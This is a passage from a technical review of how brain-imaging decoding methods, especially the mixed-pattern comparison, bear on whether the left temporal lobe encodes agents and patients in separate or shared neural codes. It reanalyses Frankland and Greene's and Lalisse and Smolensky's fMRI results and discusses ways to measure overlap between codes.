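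The gap grows if all the images share a strong average response, because the extra noise then lowers the correlation between the unseen pair's prediction and the image. With 200 voxels and Lalisse and Smolensky's 24 training images per pair, the mixed-pattern decoder would be right about 29% of the time. These figures assume independent noise and perfect whitening, so they are not estimates for the actual brain regions. But they show that a region with no information about either role could produce a mixed-pattern advantage as large as the 1 or 2 percentage points by which most of Lalisse and Smolensky's results exceeded 25%.

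Researchers therefore need to measure chance by running the complete analysis on noise or on shuffled data. Frankland and Greene ran a similar check on their 2020 models. They scrambled the labels 10,000 times for one participant and confirmed that the average score was close to zero. For the mixed-pattern model, researchers should keep each sentence's labels together when shuffling, so that no shuffled sentence repeats a noun.

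A simpler solution is to remove the repeated-noun candidate from both models. The three remaining candidates have equal variances, and chance accuracy is one in three. This also removes the false positive in a region that encodes only patients, because the 33% accuracy for agents there then equals chance.

The models also whiten the images differently, because each estimates the noise from its own residuals. If the codes overlap, this helps the single-pattern model, because its residuals include the patient signal and whitening suppresses it. In the earlier two-unit example, ideal whitening eliminated the mixed-pattern advantage. Separate whitening therefore usually hides overlap.

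If the estimate of the noise is poor, separate whitening can instead create an advantage for an orthogonal code. Suppose the agent adds ±(1, 2) and the patient adds ±(6, −3), with very little noise. The two patterns are orthogonal. A crude form of whitening divides each voxel by its standard deviation and ignores the correlations between voxels. For the single-pattern model, almost all of the variation comes from the patient, so the two voxels are divided by about 6 and 3. The agent pattern becomes (1/6, 2/3) and the patient pattern becomes (1, −1). These patterns overlap so much that the single-pattern model's accuracy in decoding the agent falls to chance. The mixed-pattern model's residuals contain only noise, so its patterns stay orthogonal and it decodes every agent correctly.

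Lalisse and Smolensky tried this crude whitening and rejected it because all their models performed worse. Their preferred method estimates the correlations but shrinks the estimates to reduce error, so it could cause a milder form of the same distortion. The crude method would not affect a disjoint code, because rescaling each voxel separately leaves the patterns disjoint.

Using the same whitening for both models would make the comparison fairer. For brain scans, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte suggest estimating the noise from the residuals of the time-series model, the regression that first extracts a response to each event from the continuous recording. If that regression has a separate term for every trial, it accounts for both the agent and patient signals, so neither remains in the residuals.

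### From non-orthogonal patterns to shared voxels

Disjoint patterns are orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, but the two models compare patterns after whitening. The inner product of two whitened patterns u and v is

u · Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the noise covariance matrix. If the noise is correlated between voxels, whitening mixes them, and disjoint patterns are no longer guaranteed to be orthogonal.

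If the noise in two voxels has equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, whitening the disjoint patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives them a cosine of −0.5, so they are 120° apart. When the patient is three times as strong as the agent, the single-pattern model can no longer identify the agent, because 3 × 0.5 is greater than 1. With weak noise, the mixed-pattern model still identifies every agent, so it has a large advantage even though no voxel in the region responds to both roles. Without whitening, both models would be right every time.

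This example assumes that both models use the same whitening. If the single-pattern model used its own residuals, it would suppress most of the interference. Shared whitening therefore makes the models more comparable, but it also weakens the inference from a mixed-pattern advantage to shared voxels. Correlation between voxels is a realistic possibility, since Lalisse and Smolensky describe fMRI noise as highly correlated and found that ignoring the correlations reduced accuracy.

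Whitening can also hide overlap. With the same noise, the patterns (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) share the first voxel and are about 63° apart, but whitening makes them exactly orthogonal.

Pearson correlation changes the angle again, because it subtracts each pattern's mean across voxels. If the agent raises activity equally in the first two of four voxels and the patient does the same in the other two, the patterns are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their inner product is 0, but their Pearson correlation is −1.

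The angle between two patterns therefore depends on the choice of inner product. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) makes this point about artificial networks. If a layer's activity h feeds into a linear layer with weights W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D, such as a whitening matrix. But the inner product of two patterns u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD.

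Cain applied such a transformation to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of activity vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed the ten other images with the most similar activity to each image, once before the transformation and once after. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of images in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

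*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses an inner product chosen to suit a question about meaning. This "causal inner product" for language models is equivalent to whitening with the covariance of the vectors that represent possible output words. Under it, concepts that can vary independently should be roughly orthogonal, so a value far from zero suggests that two concepts remain associated, but it doesn't show whether they use the same units.

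Changing to coordinates that mix voxels can change whether a claim about shared voxels holds. Researchers can test such a claim without measuring any angle, by checking whether changing the agent and changing the patient both affect the same voxel. The noise-whitened inner product is more useful for asking how well a linear decoder can separate the roles, because it accounts for the noise that limits decoding.

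### From shared voxels to shared neurons

Two roles can share voxels without sharing neurons, because a voxel combines signals from many neurons, and blood flow and image processing can spread those signals further. Lalisse and Smolensky's data had 1.5-millimetre voxels and some additional smoothing. Suppose one group of neurons responds only to agents and a neighbouring group only to patients. Each group has its own voxel, which gets 80% of its signal from that group and 20% from the other. The measured patterns for agents and patients are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.47, although no neuron responds to both roles.

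Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, examined how often this kind of mixing misleads researchers. They studied pattern generalization, in which researchers test whether the difference in activity between two classes in one context resembles the difference in another. In their first simulation, one set of neurons distinguished the classes in the first context and a separate set did so in the second. Ten simulated sensors recorded overlapping weighted averages of the 100 neurons, and each simulated experiment had 20 participants. Any significant generalization was a false positive, because no neuron contributed in both contexts.

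When responses were equally likely to be positive or negative and varied independently between participants, 5% of experiments gave a significant result, as expected from the threshold. The rate approached 100% in extreme cases where one class consistently produced more activity than the other, or where all participants had the same patterns. A second simulation used realistic models of how magnetic signals travel from the brain to sensors outside the head. With 19 participants and a realistic signal strength, 70% of experiments gave false positives when the two representations were 50 millimetres apart.

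Their remedy is to calculate how much generalization to expect if the two representations had the same direction. For a suitable distance measure, this is the geometric mean of the signal strengths in the two contexts. Dividing the observed generalization by this value in effect estimates the cosine between the two patterns.

In the simulations, the false overlaps were usually far below the value expected for identical patterns, but they reached about 0.7 times that value when both sets of neurons were in the same area and the signal was strong. Sandhaeger and Siegel then counted a result as positive only if it was significant and not significantly below the value expected for identical patterns. This reduced false positives to the expected rate or lower, except when both sets of neurons were in the same area and the signal was weak. The calculation does not work for classification accuracy,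 because accuracy is not proportional to signal strength.

Applying these results to the mixed-pattern comparison makes the problem look worse. In Sandhaeger and Siegel's test, a false overlap can be positive in some participants and negative in others, so it averages out if their patterns are independent. But an overlap of either sign interferes with the single-pattern model, so its effect on the mixed-pattern advantage does not average out.

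The size of the advantage also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the overlap. A very strong patient signal can obscure the agent signal even when the two patterns are almost orthogonal. Such a small overlap could easily come from mixing between separate groups of neurons, and measuring the cosine would show how small it was.

### What the comparison cannot tell apart

Even if all the conditions hold, the absence of a mixed-pattern advantage would not show that the variables are encoded in disjoint voxels, because an orthogonal code in shared voxels gives the same result.

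A mixed-pattern advantage also does not show that a region encodes roles. A region that encodes only which nouns are present produces a large advantage, because the mixed-pattern model is given the true patient. It is correct to conclude that this region's agent and patient patterns are non-orthogonal, but the region has no information about who did what.

Lalisse and Smolensky used a role-swapped form of cross-decoding to check whether a region encodes only nouns, without their roles. They fitted the mixed-pattern model with the correct roles, then swapped the roles when testing it. For "the dog chased the cat", the swapped model uses the cat's agent pattern and tries each noun's patient pattern to identify the dog. If the region encodes only nouns, the swap makes no difference and accuracy is still 100%.

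In a region with unrelated patterns for the two roles, swapped accuracy should be below chance. The image contains p(cat), so the best match among the swapped predictions is a(cat) + p(cat), and the decoder picks the cat. Without noise, the decoder is always wrong. With a weak signal, the bias is smaller, and swapped accuracy could be close to 25% whether the patterns are partly shared between roles or completely separate. Removing the repeated-noun candidate would eliminate this bias as well, and role-specific patterns would then give chance accuracy of one in three.

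Frankland and Greene (2020) included a more direct test, using sentence pairs such as "the crow surprised the moose" and "the moose surprised the crow". They generated a prediction for each sentence and checked which was closer to the observed activity. If a region encodes only the nouns, the two predictions are the same and accuracy cannot be better than 50%. A region that encodes only one of the roles would still pass, so passing shows that a region is sensitive to roles but not that it encodes both.

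The table gives the expected accuracy for agents in several hypothetical regions. There are four nouns, all of them candidate agents, and no noun repeats within a sentence. Except in the last row, there is no noise or whitening. In every region that adds its patterns, the patterns for different nouns in the same role are orthogonal and equally long. In the non-orthogonal region, the patient patterns are three times as long as the agent patterns, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with the agent pattern of one other noun.

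| What the region encodes | Single-pattern | Mixed-pattern | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, disjoint code | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both roles, orthogonal code in shared voxels | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both roles, non-orthogonal code | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Each agent-patient pair in its own voxel | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Patients only | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Nouns without roles | 50% | 100% | 100% |
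| Nothing (independent noise) | 25% | 26% or more | 26% or more |

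## The brain evidence: agents and patients in the left temporal lobe

Lalisse and Smolensky tried their method on brain images that Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene had collected for a 2015 study. Frankland and Greene had concluded that two neighbouring patches of the left temporal lobe hold the agent and the patient separately, but Lalisse and Smolensky concluded that both patches hold both roles, in overlapping patterns. Both analyses depend on very small effects, and the case for overlap is weak.

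### Separate regions for agents and patients

Frankland and Greene first looked for brain regions that distinguish sentences with the same words but different meanings. In Experiment 1, people in a scanner read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck" (an example from *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*). A linear classifier could tell the two meanings apart from activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a region on the side of the brain near the ear.

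*Man Bites Dog*, Frankland's dissertation (Frankland, Greene and colleagues, 2015), reports that activity in this region also predicted responses in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Those responses depended on who did what to whom, as in the contrast between "the baby kicked the grandfather" and "the grandfather kicked the baby". This suggests that other parts of the brain may use this information, although a correlation between two regions cannot prove it.

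Experiment 1 does not show how the region arranges the roles, because a classifier can separate the two truck sentences using only the agent, only the patient, or both. Experiment 2 therefore decoded each role separately. Twenty-five people read sentences made from four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) and five verbs (chased, scratched, bumped, approached and blocked). No sentence used the same noun in both roles, which left 60 propositions. Each person saw each proposition six times, for 360 trials, with half of the presentations in the passive voice. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 3.5 seconds, followed by a 7.5-second pause, and a comprehension question came after a third of the trials.

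The researchers used a searchlight analysis. They trained a classifier on the activity in a small neighbourhood of voxels, recorded its accuracy at the central voxel, and repeated this across the brain to build a map. Each neighbourhood contained roughly a million neurons, according to Yale Scientific, so even a perfectly clean map would provide little information about single neurons. The researchers trained the classifiers on sentences with four of the verbs and tested them on sentences with the fifth.

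The map showed two adjacent regions. One, on the upper bank of the groove called the superior temporal sulcus, carried significant information about agents but not about patients. The other, on the outer side of the ridge just above that groove, did the reverse. Frankland and Greene compared the regions to a computer's data registers, which each hold the current value of one variable. Under this register hypothesis, the location of the activity indicates the role and its pattern indicates the filler. Under Lalisse and Smolensky's distributed hypothesis, the two roles share voxels, so the pattern must also indicate the role.

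How the registers would represent a dog or a cat is unclear. Frankland and colleagues found no positive evidence that the patterns reflect either the sound of the nouns or their meaning. The evidence that the general area matters for roles is better. Frankland and Greene cite earlier work showing that damage there impairs people on tasks that require assigning roles. They also note that Wang and colleagues found information in a nearby area about who did what to whom when people watched videos.

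Some linguists were unimpressed by the 2015 paper. The blog Faculty of Language (2015) complained that cognitive neuroscientists seem to think behavioural evidence, however strong, is inherently unable to contribute much. The complaint is partly fair, because behaviour is enough to show that people distinguish agents from patients. But it can't show whether the brain represents the two roles in different voxels, which is where the register and distributed hypotheses differ.

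### Chance and the missing sentences

Lalisse and Smolensky tested their results against a nominal chance level of 25%, as did Frankland and Greene in a later reanalysis of the same recordings. No sentence used the same noun as both agent and patient, so a decoder could score slightly above 25% on a role that a region does not encode. Neither analysis adjusted the chance level for this. The original effects were no larger than 1 percentage point, so even a small bias could matter.

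However, the bias is unlikely to have created the two regions. A region that encodes only patients would still score higher for patients, and one that encodes the nouns without their roles would score equally for both. Neither case would produce a region where agents are easier to decode than patients next to one where patients are easier to decode than agents.

A false negative is a more serious possibility. The largest effects are under 1 percentage point, so failing to find patient information in the agent region is weak evidence that it is absent. Frankland and Greene also found an interaction, meaning that the difference between agent and patient decoding varied between the regions. This is better evidence that the regions differ than one significant and one non-significant result. But the interaction would also occur if both regions encoded both roles in different proportions, which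 Lalisse and Smolensky designed their comparison to detect.

### The mixed-pattern reanalysis

Lalisse and Smolensky reanalyzed the data from Experiment 2, which Frankland shared with them, and describe the reanalysis as exploratory. They used the agent and patient regions from the original study, which had located each participant's regions using the other participants' scans. They averaged the images from the 7.5 seconds after each sentence into one image per trial and kept the original verb-by-verb test. In each round, they trained the models on 288 trials and tested them on the remaining 72.

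The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 participants. An asterisk marks accuracy significantly above 25%, and the last column converts the difference between the models into trials per person.

| Voxels | Role decoded | Single-pattern | Mixed-pattern | Gain | Extra correct trials out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent region | agent | .256 | .261* | .005 | 1.8 |
| Agent region | patient | .256 | .263* | .007 | 2.5 |
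| Patient region | agent | .259 | .260* | .001 | 0.4 |
| Patient region | patient | .265* | .273* | .008 | 2.9 |
| Both regions | agent | .259* | .261* | .002 | 0.7 |
| Both regions | patient | .266* | .271* | .005 | 1.8 |

The mixed-pattern model did better in all six comparisons, and its accuracy was always significantly above 25%. Lalisse and Smolensky infer that both regions carry information about both roles. They also infer that the patterns within each region are non-orthogonal, which they regard as inconsistent with separate registers.

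These effects are small even for brain imaging. If all 25 people's trials were decoded by guessing, the average accuracy would have a standard deviation of about .005. The single-pattern results in the agent region are little more than one standard deviation above chance. In the patient region, agent decoding went from non-significant to significant when accuracy rose from .259 to .260, which is about one extra correct trial for every three people. A change that small is almost no evidence about whether the region encodes agents.

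The direct comparisons between the models are more informative, but the paper reports them inconsistently. In the discussion section, the mixed-pattern model is significantly better for patients, with p = .010 in the agent region, .030 in the patient region and .047 for both regions together. The results section gives .012 for the agent region and describes the comparison as between the patient-only model and mixed-pattern decoding of agents. That description is probably a mistake, because in the patient region mixed-pattern accuracy for agents (.260) was lower than patient-only accuracy (.265). The discussion section's version fits the accuracies, and the paper's conclusion also refers to patients.

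The evidence for an advantage comes from patient decoding, and the paper reports no significant improvement for agents. Lalisse and Smolensky did not correct for multiple comparisons, following the original study's convention for analyses of this kind. If all six comparisons in the table count, a Bonferroni correction requires p to be below .0083, and none of the three results passes. If only the four comparisons in the two separate regions count, the threshold is .0125, and the result for patients in the agent region passes. The tests against chance were one-tailed, looking only for accuracy above 25%. If the comparisons between models were also one-tailed, two-tailed tests would double their p-values to .020, .060 and .094.

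### Swapping the roles

Lalisse and Smolensky's role-swapped test, which checks whether the fitted patterns are specific to a role, gave these results:

| Voxels | Agents, correct roles | Agents, swapped roles | Patients, correct roles | Patients, swapped roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent region | .261 | .255 (p = .124) | .263 | .255 (p = .194) |
| Patient region | .260 | .258 (p = .089) | .273 | .251 (p = .401) |
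| Both regions | .261 | .259 (p = .015) | .271 | .251 (p = .427) |

With swapped roles, the only significant result was for agents over the voxels of both regions. Lalisse and Smolensky take this to suggest that the agent patterns are highly role-selective and the patient patterns less so. The patient patterns, they suggest, may include a component common to both roles, such as a response to the dog whether it is chasing or being chased. They warn that the results are hard to interpret because every swapped prediction contains both an agent pattern and a patient pattern. They call the evidence for role-selectivity equivocal.

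Comparing the swapped accuracies with the ordinary ones is more useful than testing each for significance. Across both regions, swapping the roles lowered agent accuracy by only .002, less than one trial per person, so most of the apparent success with agents may not depend on their role. For patients, the swap lowered accuracy by .020, or about seven trials per person. The regions are therefore unlikely to encode only the nouns, because then swapping the roles would not have changed either accuracy.

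### Is overlap the best explanation?

The mixed-pattern model is biased against the same-noun candidate. Because that candidate is always wrong, the bias raises the model's chance level to about 26% in a region with many voxels and only independent noise. The model's three accuracies for agents are .261, .260 and .261.

The real bias may be smaller, because the swapped tests use the same four candidates and should share the bias, yet their average accuracy was only about .255. But role-specific patterns push swapped accuracy down, so .255 may underestimate the baseline. Using either figure as the baseline removes much or all of the evidence for agents. Patient decoding in the patient region still stands out at .273, but that region had the clearest single-pattern result, and Frankland and Greene would expect to find patients there.

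Interference is also unlikely to explain gains this large. A strong patient signal can hide a weak agent signal, but a signal that strong should be easy to decode, and no single-pattern accuracy exceeded .266. In a simple model with equal noise in every voxel, signals this weak would add less than 1% to the variance of the decoder's scores, and removing that variance would raise accuracy by far less than .001. The decoder could miss a strong signal that changed from verb to verb, since it was always tested on a new verb. But the mixed-pattern model could not have predicted that signal either, so it could not have removed the interference.

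The one exception to this calculation is a noun with similar patterns in both roles. When the decoder looks for the patient, the agent's noun is always a wrong answer, and its pattern in the image would consistently support that answer. This interference could lower single-pattern accuracy enough to matter. But a gain as large as .008 would require the noun's two patterns to be very similar, and swapping the roles should then have left much of the patient accuracy intact. Instead, patient accuracy fell to .251 in the patient region. Each accuracy has a random error of about .005, so this result doesn't rule out interference, but it makes interference a less plausible explanation than the bias in the candidates.

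Running the full analysis on shuffled labels could settle much of this. If it gave the mixed-pattern model an advantage of .005, the reported gains would need no further explanation. Lalisse and Smolensky instead used t-tests against 25%.

Even if both regions contain both roles, the roles may have separate voxels. Lalisse and Smolensky mention that the two regions overlapped and that they removed the duplicate voxels before combining them. The boundaries also came from other people's brains, and exact layout varies from person to person. A region could therefore easily include both agent voxels and patient voxels from the same person. It would then contain two disjoint registers, and finding both roles there would not be evidence of a shared code.

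### The missing agent result

The single-pattern reanalysis did not reproduce the original finding in the agent region. Accuracy was .256 for both agents and patients, and the result for agents was not significant. Lalisse and Smolensky point to differences in method. Frankland and Greene trained a linear classifier, which can suppress the patient's pattern, whereas the reanalysis used template matching.

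The two studies also measured a region's accuracy differently. Frankland and Greene averaged the searchlight accuracies of all the voxels in a region, while Lalisse and Smolensky decoded from the whole region at once. A searchlight centred near the edge of a region includes voxels beyond it, so Frankland and Greene's accuracies may partly reflect information from outside the region. The patient region was generally much larger than the agent region, which Lalisse and Smolensky suggest may explain its higher accuracy. If so, the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about the two regions' roles.

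The agent effect was similar in size in the two analyses. It was at most .010 above chance in the original and .006 in the reanalysis, a difference well within the random error. However, the selectivity for agents disappeared in the reanalysis, where patients also reached .256. This weakens the case for an agent register, because the result should not depend so heavily on the choice of decoder. But it does little to support a shared code, since neither role was significantly decodable in that region without the mixed-pattern model.

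### A larger experiment with new sentences

In 2020, Frankland and Greene published an experiment with more people and more varied sentences. They scanned 55 people and analysed data from 48, after excluding five for poor comprehension and two for moving too much. They combined six animals and eight verbs into 240 sentences, again never using the same noun twice in a sentence, and each person read every sentence once. The researchers wanted the sentences to be unfamiliar, so they checked that a web search returned none of them.

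Their encoding models learned from 200 sentences and predicted each voxel's responses to the other 40. The researchers compared every prediction with every response and asked whether the error was smaller when the two belonged to the same sentence. They tested three descriptions:

| Model | What it records | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | which animals appear | 6 |
| Broad roles | each animal in each of four general roles | 24 |
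| Narrow roles | each animal as, for example, chaser or one chased | 96 |

The search covered the 275 voxels in the union of the 2015 agent and patient regions. Only the broad-role model succeeded there, in a cluster of 13 voxels (p = .03). Its advantage over the narrow-role model was marginally significant in a follow-up test without correction for multiple comparisons (p = .063). The results therefore favour broad role patterns in this region but do not exclude the alternatives.

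Frankland and Greene also tested whether the region represents grammatical or causal roles. The animal that has the experience is the grammatical object in "the hawk surprised the moose" but the subject in "the hawk noticed the moose". They compared a model that grouped the nouns by grammar with one that grouped them by cause and effect. The causal model groups whatever is noticed with agents and whoever notices it with patients. It predicted activity in the region significantly (p = .01), while the grammatical model did not (p = .16). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the models (p = .14), so the evidence that the region favors meaning over grammar is only suggestive.

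When Frankland and Greene modelled each role separately, they found a cluster of 29 voxels for agents (p = .015) and an adjacent one of 18 voxels for patients (p = .042). The agent cluster was nearer the middle of the brain, as in 2015, but this time there was no interaction between region and role (p = .71). They say these results do not provide evidence that the regions are role-selective, and the register comparison depends on that selectivity.

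The lack of sentences with the same noun as both agent and patient is less of a concern here. Suppose a voxel responds only to patients. With six nouns, an agent model would still predict a little of its activity, because each agent rules out one patient. But the squared-error score depends on the size of the predictions, so the false agent signal would be about a twenty-fifth as large as the genuine patient signal. It is unlikely to explain an agent cluster next to a patient cluster.

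The experiment is not a fully independent check on the 2015 result, because the 2015 paper's supporting information had already reported that a subset of these recordings replicated Experiment 2. The third experiment in Frankland's dissertation, which replicated the layout and also separated meaning from grammar, probably used these recordings too. The same recordings may therefore have produced a successful replication under one analysis and the missing interaction under another.

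None of the 2020 tests measures the angle between the two codes. The broad-role model includes both agents and patients, so it is additive like the mixed-pattern model. But Frankland and Greene compared it with models of nouns and verb-specific roles. They did not check whether adding patients to the model improved predictions in the agent cluster, which would have tested whether both roles affect the same voxels.

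Their results for verbs fit the register picture better. They found a cluster of 83 voxels in the left superior temporal gyrus, in front of the agent and patient regions, whose activity predicted the verb regardless of the nouns that accompanied it. If that result holds, the left temporal lobe may represent "what was done" separately from "who did it" and "to whom", at least at the scale of a few millimetres.

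The hippocampus, deeper in the temporal lobe, behaved differently. An additive code should produce more similar activity for two sentences that share a part, such as "the moose surprised the hawk" and "the moose surprised the cow". In a small area at the front of the left hippocampus, such sentences produced less similar activity than unrelated ones. The effect was borderline in the initial search (p = .055) and reached p = .04 in an uncorrected follow-up. A mixed-pattern model would be poorly suited to this area, because its assumption that patterns add together may fail there.

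### Verbs, patients and sentence structure

In data from 25 people, Frankland and Greene found verb-specific information for patients but not agents in a cluster of 262 voxels in the left middle temporal gyrus, just below the regions discussed so far. Patients were significantly easier to decode there than agents (p = .02).

The same researchers then used the data from the 48 people to test models that combined the roles. A model with verb-specific patients and general agents predicted activity in a cluster of 43 voxels that partly overlapped the earlier one. The reverse model, with verb-specific agents and general patients, produced no significant cluster. The direct comparison between the two models was not significant (p = .21), as with several of the other contrasts, so the asymmetry may be less pronounced than the separate results suggest.

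One part of this analysis comes close to a mixed-pattern comparison: the combined model predicted the region's activity better than its patient terms alone (p = .006) or its agent terms alone (p = .007). This is firmer evidence that one region carries information about both roles than anything in Lalisse and Smolensky's table. But orthogonal patterns would give the same result, because an encoding model improves whenever a new term explains more of the activity. The result would also be the same if some voxels in the cluster responded to agents and others to patients.

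In a more recent experiment, 30 people read 108 sentences, many of which rearranged the same words. The researchers compared the similarity of the brain responses with the similarity predicted by several models. For 918 pairs of sentences with shared vocabulary, the predictions of a model that averaged the word vectors had a correlation of −0.20 with the similarities measured in the brain's language network. The correlation was 0.07 for a model with a separate vector for each role and 0.05 for a graph of the relations in the sentence.

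The large difference between the averaging model and the other two suggests that role information affects the response to a sentence. The positive correlations are very small, so even the better models describe the brain poorly. The separate role vectors resemble registers, but their success isn't evidence for registers over an orthogonal code in shared voxels, because rotating all the patterns together would mix the roles across voxels without changing how similar any two sentences were.

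No one appears to have repeated the mixed-pattern comparison on a second set of brain data. A new experiment would need more than 25 people. If the true gain for patients over both regions is the one Lalisse and Smolensky observed, a two-tailed test would need about 45 to 65 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The lower figure applies if their reported p-value was already two-tailed. The 48-person recordings could be used for a first attempt, although they contain only 240 trials per person. Removing the same-noun candidate would leave five candidate animals for both models, so chance would be 20%.

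## Other joint tests: measuring the overlap between codes directly

Even a genuine mixed-pattern advantage doesn't measure how much two codes overlap. Researchers can measure the overlap more directly by fitting both variables in one regression and calculating the angle between the fitted patterns. They can also test a decoder on a condition left out of its training data, or remove one variable from an encoding model and see how much less accurately it predicts neural activity.

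### Angles between fitted patterns

The coefficients of the mixed-pattern regression give a pattern for each change of agent, such as from the man to the dog, and for each change of patient. The cosine between an agent pattern and a patient pattern measures their overlap. A variable with more than two values has several patterns, which span a subspace. In that case, researchers measure the angles between the agent and patient subspaces, or the share of one variable's variance that lies within the other's subspace.

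The true cosine doesn't depend on the strength of the signals, which is an advantage over decoding accuracy. The estimated cosine does depend on it, because every estimate contains noise. Suppose the estimates are u + e and v + f, where u and v are the true patterns and e and f are independent errors. The errors raise the inner product as often as they lower it, so on average it stays the same. But they make both vectors longer, and the cosine divides by the lengths. As a result,

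measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(rᵤ × rᵥ)

Here rᵤ = |u|² / (|u|² + |e|²) is the reliability of the first estimate, meaning the share of its squared length that comes from the true pattern, and rᵥ is the reliability of the second.

For example, suppose two patterns of length 1 across 100 units have a true cosine of 0.6. If each unit's estimate has an error variance of 0.01, the error vector has a squared length of about 1, the same as the pattern, and the reliability is 0.5. The measured cosine is then about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the patterns appear to be 73° apart instead of 53°. Doubling the number of trials would raise the measured cosine to 0.4, and halving the number would lower it to 0.2. In a region that encodes neither variable, the measured cosine would be about zero, and the two codes would look orthogonal.

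To correct for this, researchers can split the trials in half and fit the regression to each half. The cosine between the two estimates of the same pattern equals, on average, the reliability. Dividing the measured 0.3 by the reliability of 0.5 gives the true 0.6. Sandhaeger and Siegel's correction for generalization between contexts uses the same principle.

The reliability and the cosine have to be estimated from the same amount of data. If each half of the trials gives a reliability of 0.5, patterns fitted to all the trials have a reliability of about 0.67. If the cosine measured between those patterns is 0.4, dividing it by 0.5 instead of 0.67 gives 0.8, which is too high. Comparing the agent pattern from one half with the patient pattern from the other is safer.

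Using separate halves also keeps the errors independent. In the four-noun experiment, no sentence repeats a noun, so the errors in the dog's two patterns correlate at 1/3 when both are fitted to the same trials (if each role's patterns average to zero). In a region of pure noise, the two patterns would therefore have a cosine of about 0.33, and the dog would seem to have a similar pattern in both roles. Fitting them to different trials would bring the cosine to about zero.

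No correction can make up for very weak data. If the reliability is 0.05, a measured cosine of 0.03 is corrected to 0.6, but a random error of 0.03 in either direction would change the corrected value to 0 or an impossible 1.2. With signals as weak as those in Lalisse and Smolensky's regions, the corrected cosine would probably be too uncertain to be useful.

### What cross-decoding can show

Suppose a variable adds A or −A along the direction u in one condition and along v in another, with noise of standard deviation σ. A decoder that reads along u in the first condition has an accuracy in the second of

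Φ(A cos θ / σ)

provided its boundary is still in the right place. With A at twice the noise, accuracy is 97.7% if the directions are the same, 88.5% if their cosine is 0.6, and 50% if they are orthogonal. If they point in opposite directions, it is 2.3%, so accuracy well below chance is also evidence of overlap.

Successful decoding across conditions shows that the two patterns overlap, but not that they are the same. If the signal A is five times the noise, a decoder trained along one direction still reaches 84% accuracy when tested along another 78° away. To argue that two conditions share a format, researchers have to show that accuracy is as high across conditions as within them. Even equal accuracies are inconclusive when both are close to 100%, because a very strong signal can give near-perfect accuracy across conditions when the cosine between the patterns is only 0.5.

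Failure may mean that the patterns are orthogonal, that the signal is weak, or that another variable has moved the activity across the decoder's boundary, as in the earlier example with a changing patient.

Cross-decoding also assumes that the researcher knows which values correspond. Lalisse and Smolensky's role-swapped test matched each noun as agent with the same noun as patient, which seems the obvious pairing. Suppose, though, that the pattern for dog as agent overlaps with the pattern for cat as patient but not with the pattern for dog as patient. A decoder trained on agents would then tend to label a patient cat as a dog, so its accuracy would be low even though the code is non-orthogonal. Cross-decoding therefore tests whether two codes share a format, which is a narrower question than whether they overlap at all.

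### Patterns that align during learning

A code's geometry can change while ordinary decoding accuracy stays the same, as Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. Once the monkeys had learned this, a second experiment added pink and khaki, one of which followed the same rule as blue and the other the same rule as green.

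In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 356 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. They trained a classifier on the activity for one pair of colours to identify which rule applied, then tested it on the other pair. They used activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

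Decoding the rule within a pair was about as accurate in the last stage as in the first (p = .595 for the difference). Decoding it across pairs improved (p = .023, one-tailed) and ended up about as accurate as decoding within a pair. The neurons' regression coefficients also became more similar. For the rule, the correlation between coefficients for the old and new colours rose from −0.15 to 0.37. For the shape, the correlation between coefficients in old-colour and new-colour trials rose from 0.15 to 0.48. Only the later correlations were significant.

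The final correlations probably understate the alignment, because noise lowers them. If the reliability were 0.4, a measured correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.9, which would fit the success of cross-decoding. The rise is unlikely to come from better data, since decoding within a pair did not improve.

In the first stage, the correlation for the rule was slightly negative, but cross-decoding was already above chance (p = .014). The two results may differ because the cross-decoding score, as the methods section defines it, also averages in tests of whether the difference between old and new colours generalizes. That difference was prominent early on but became harder to decode with learning, so it can't explain the later rise in cross-decoding.

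Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before every session to record new neurons. The sampled neurons therefore differ between stages, so the results describe how the population changed but not how any individual neuron did.

Their first experiment is an approximate example of an orthogonal code in shared neurons. Early in learning, the neurons' coefficients for colour, shape and the combination of the two looked like independent random numbers. Each stage had roughly 90 neurons, and random patterns across that many neurons typically have cosines within about 0.1 of zero, even though almost every neuron contributes to all of the patterns. Noise would also produce random-looking coefficients, but decoders could read all three variables from the activity, so the coefficients were not only noise. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, while the combination that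 predicted the reward had not.

### Decoding one set of classes in another's subspace

Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2026) applied cross-decoding to whole subspaces in *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people doing a Stroop task, in which participants report the ink colour of a colour word and ignore the word. Two of the four ink colours matched the word on 75% of trials, and the other two matched it on 25%. These proportions swapped twice during the experiment.

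People could learn two kinds of association from this. An ink colour indicated how much control they would need to ignore the word, and a word indicated which response was most likely. The colour associations have eight classes (four colours at two levels of control), and so do the word associations (four words with two likely responses each).

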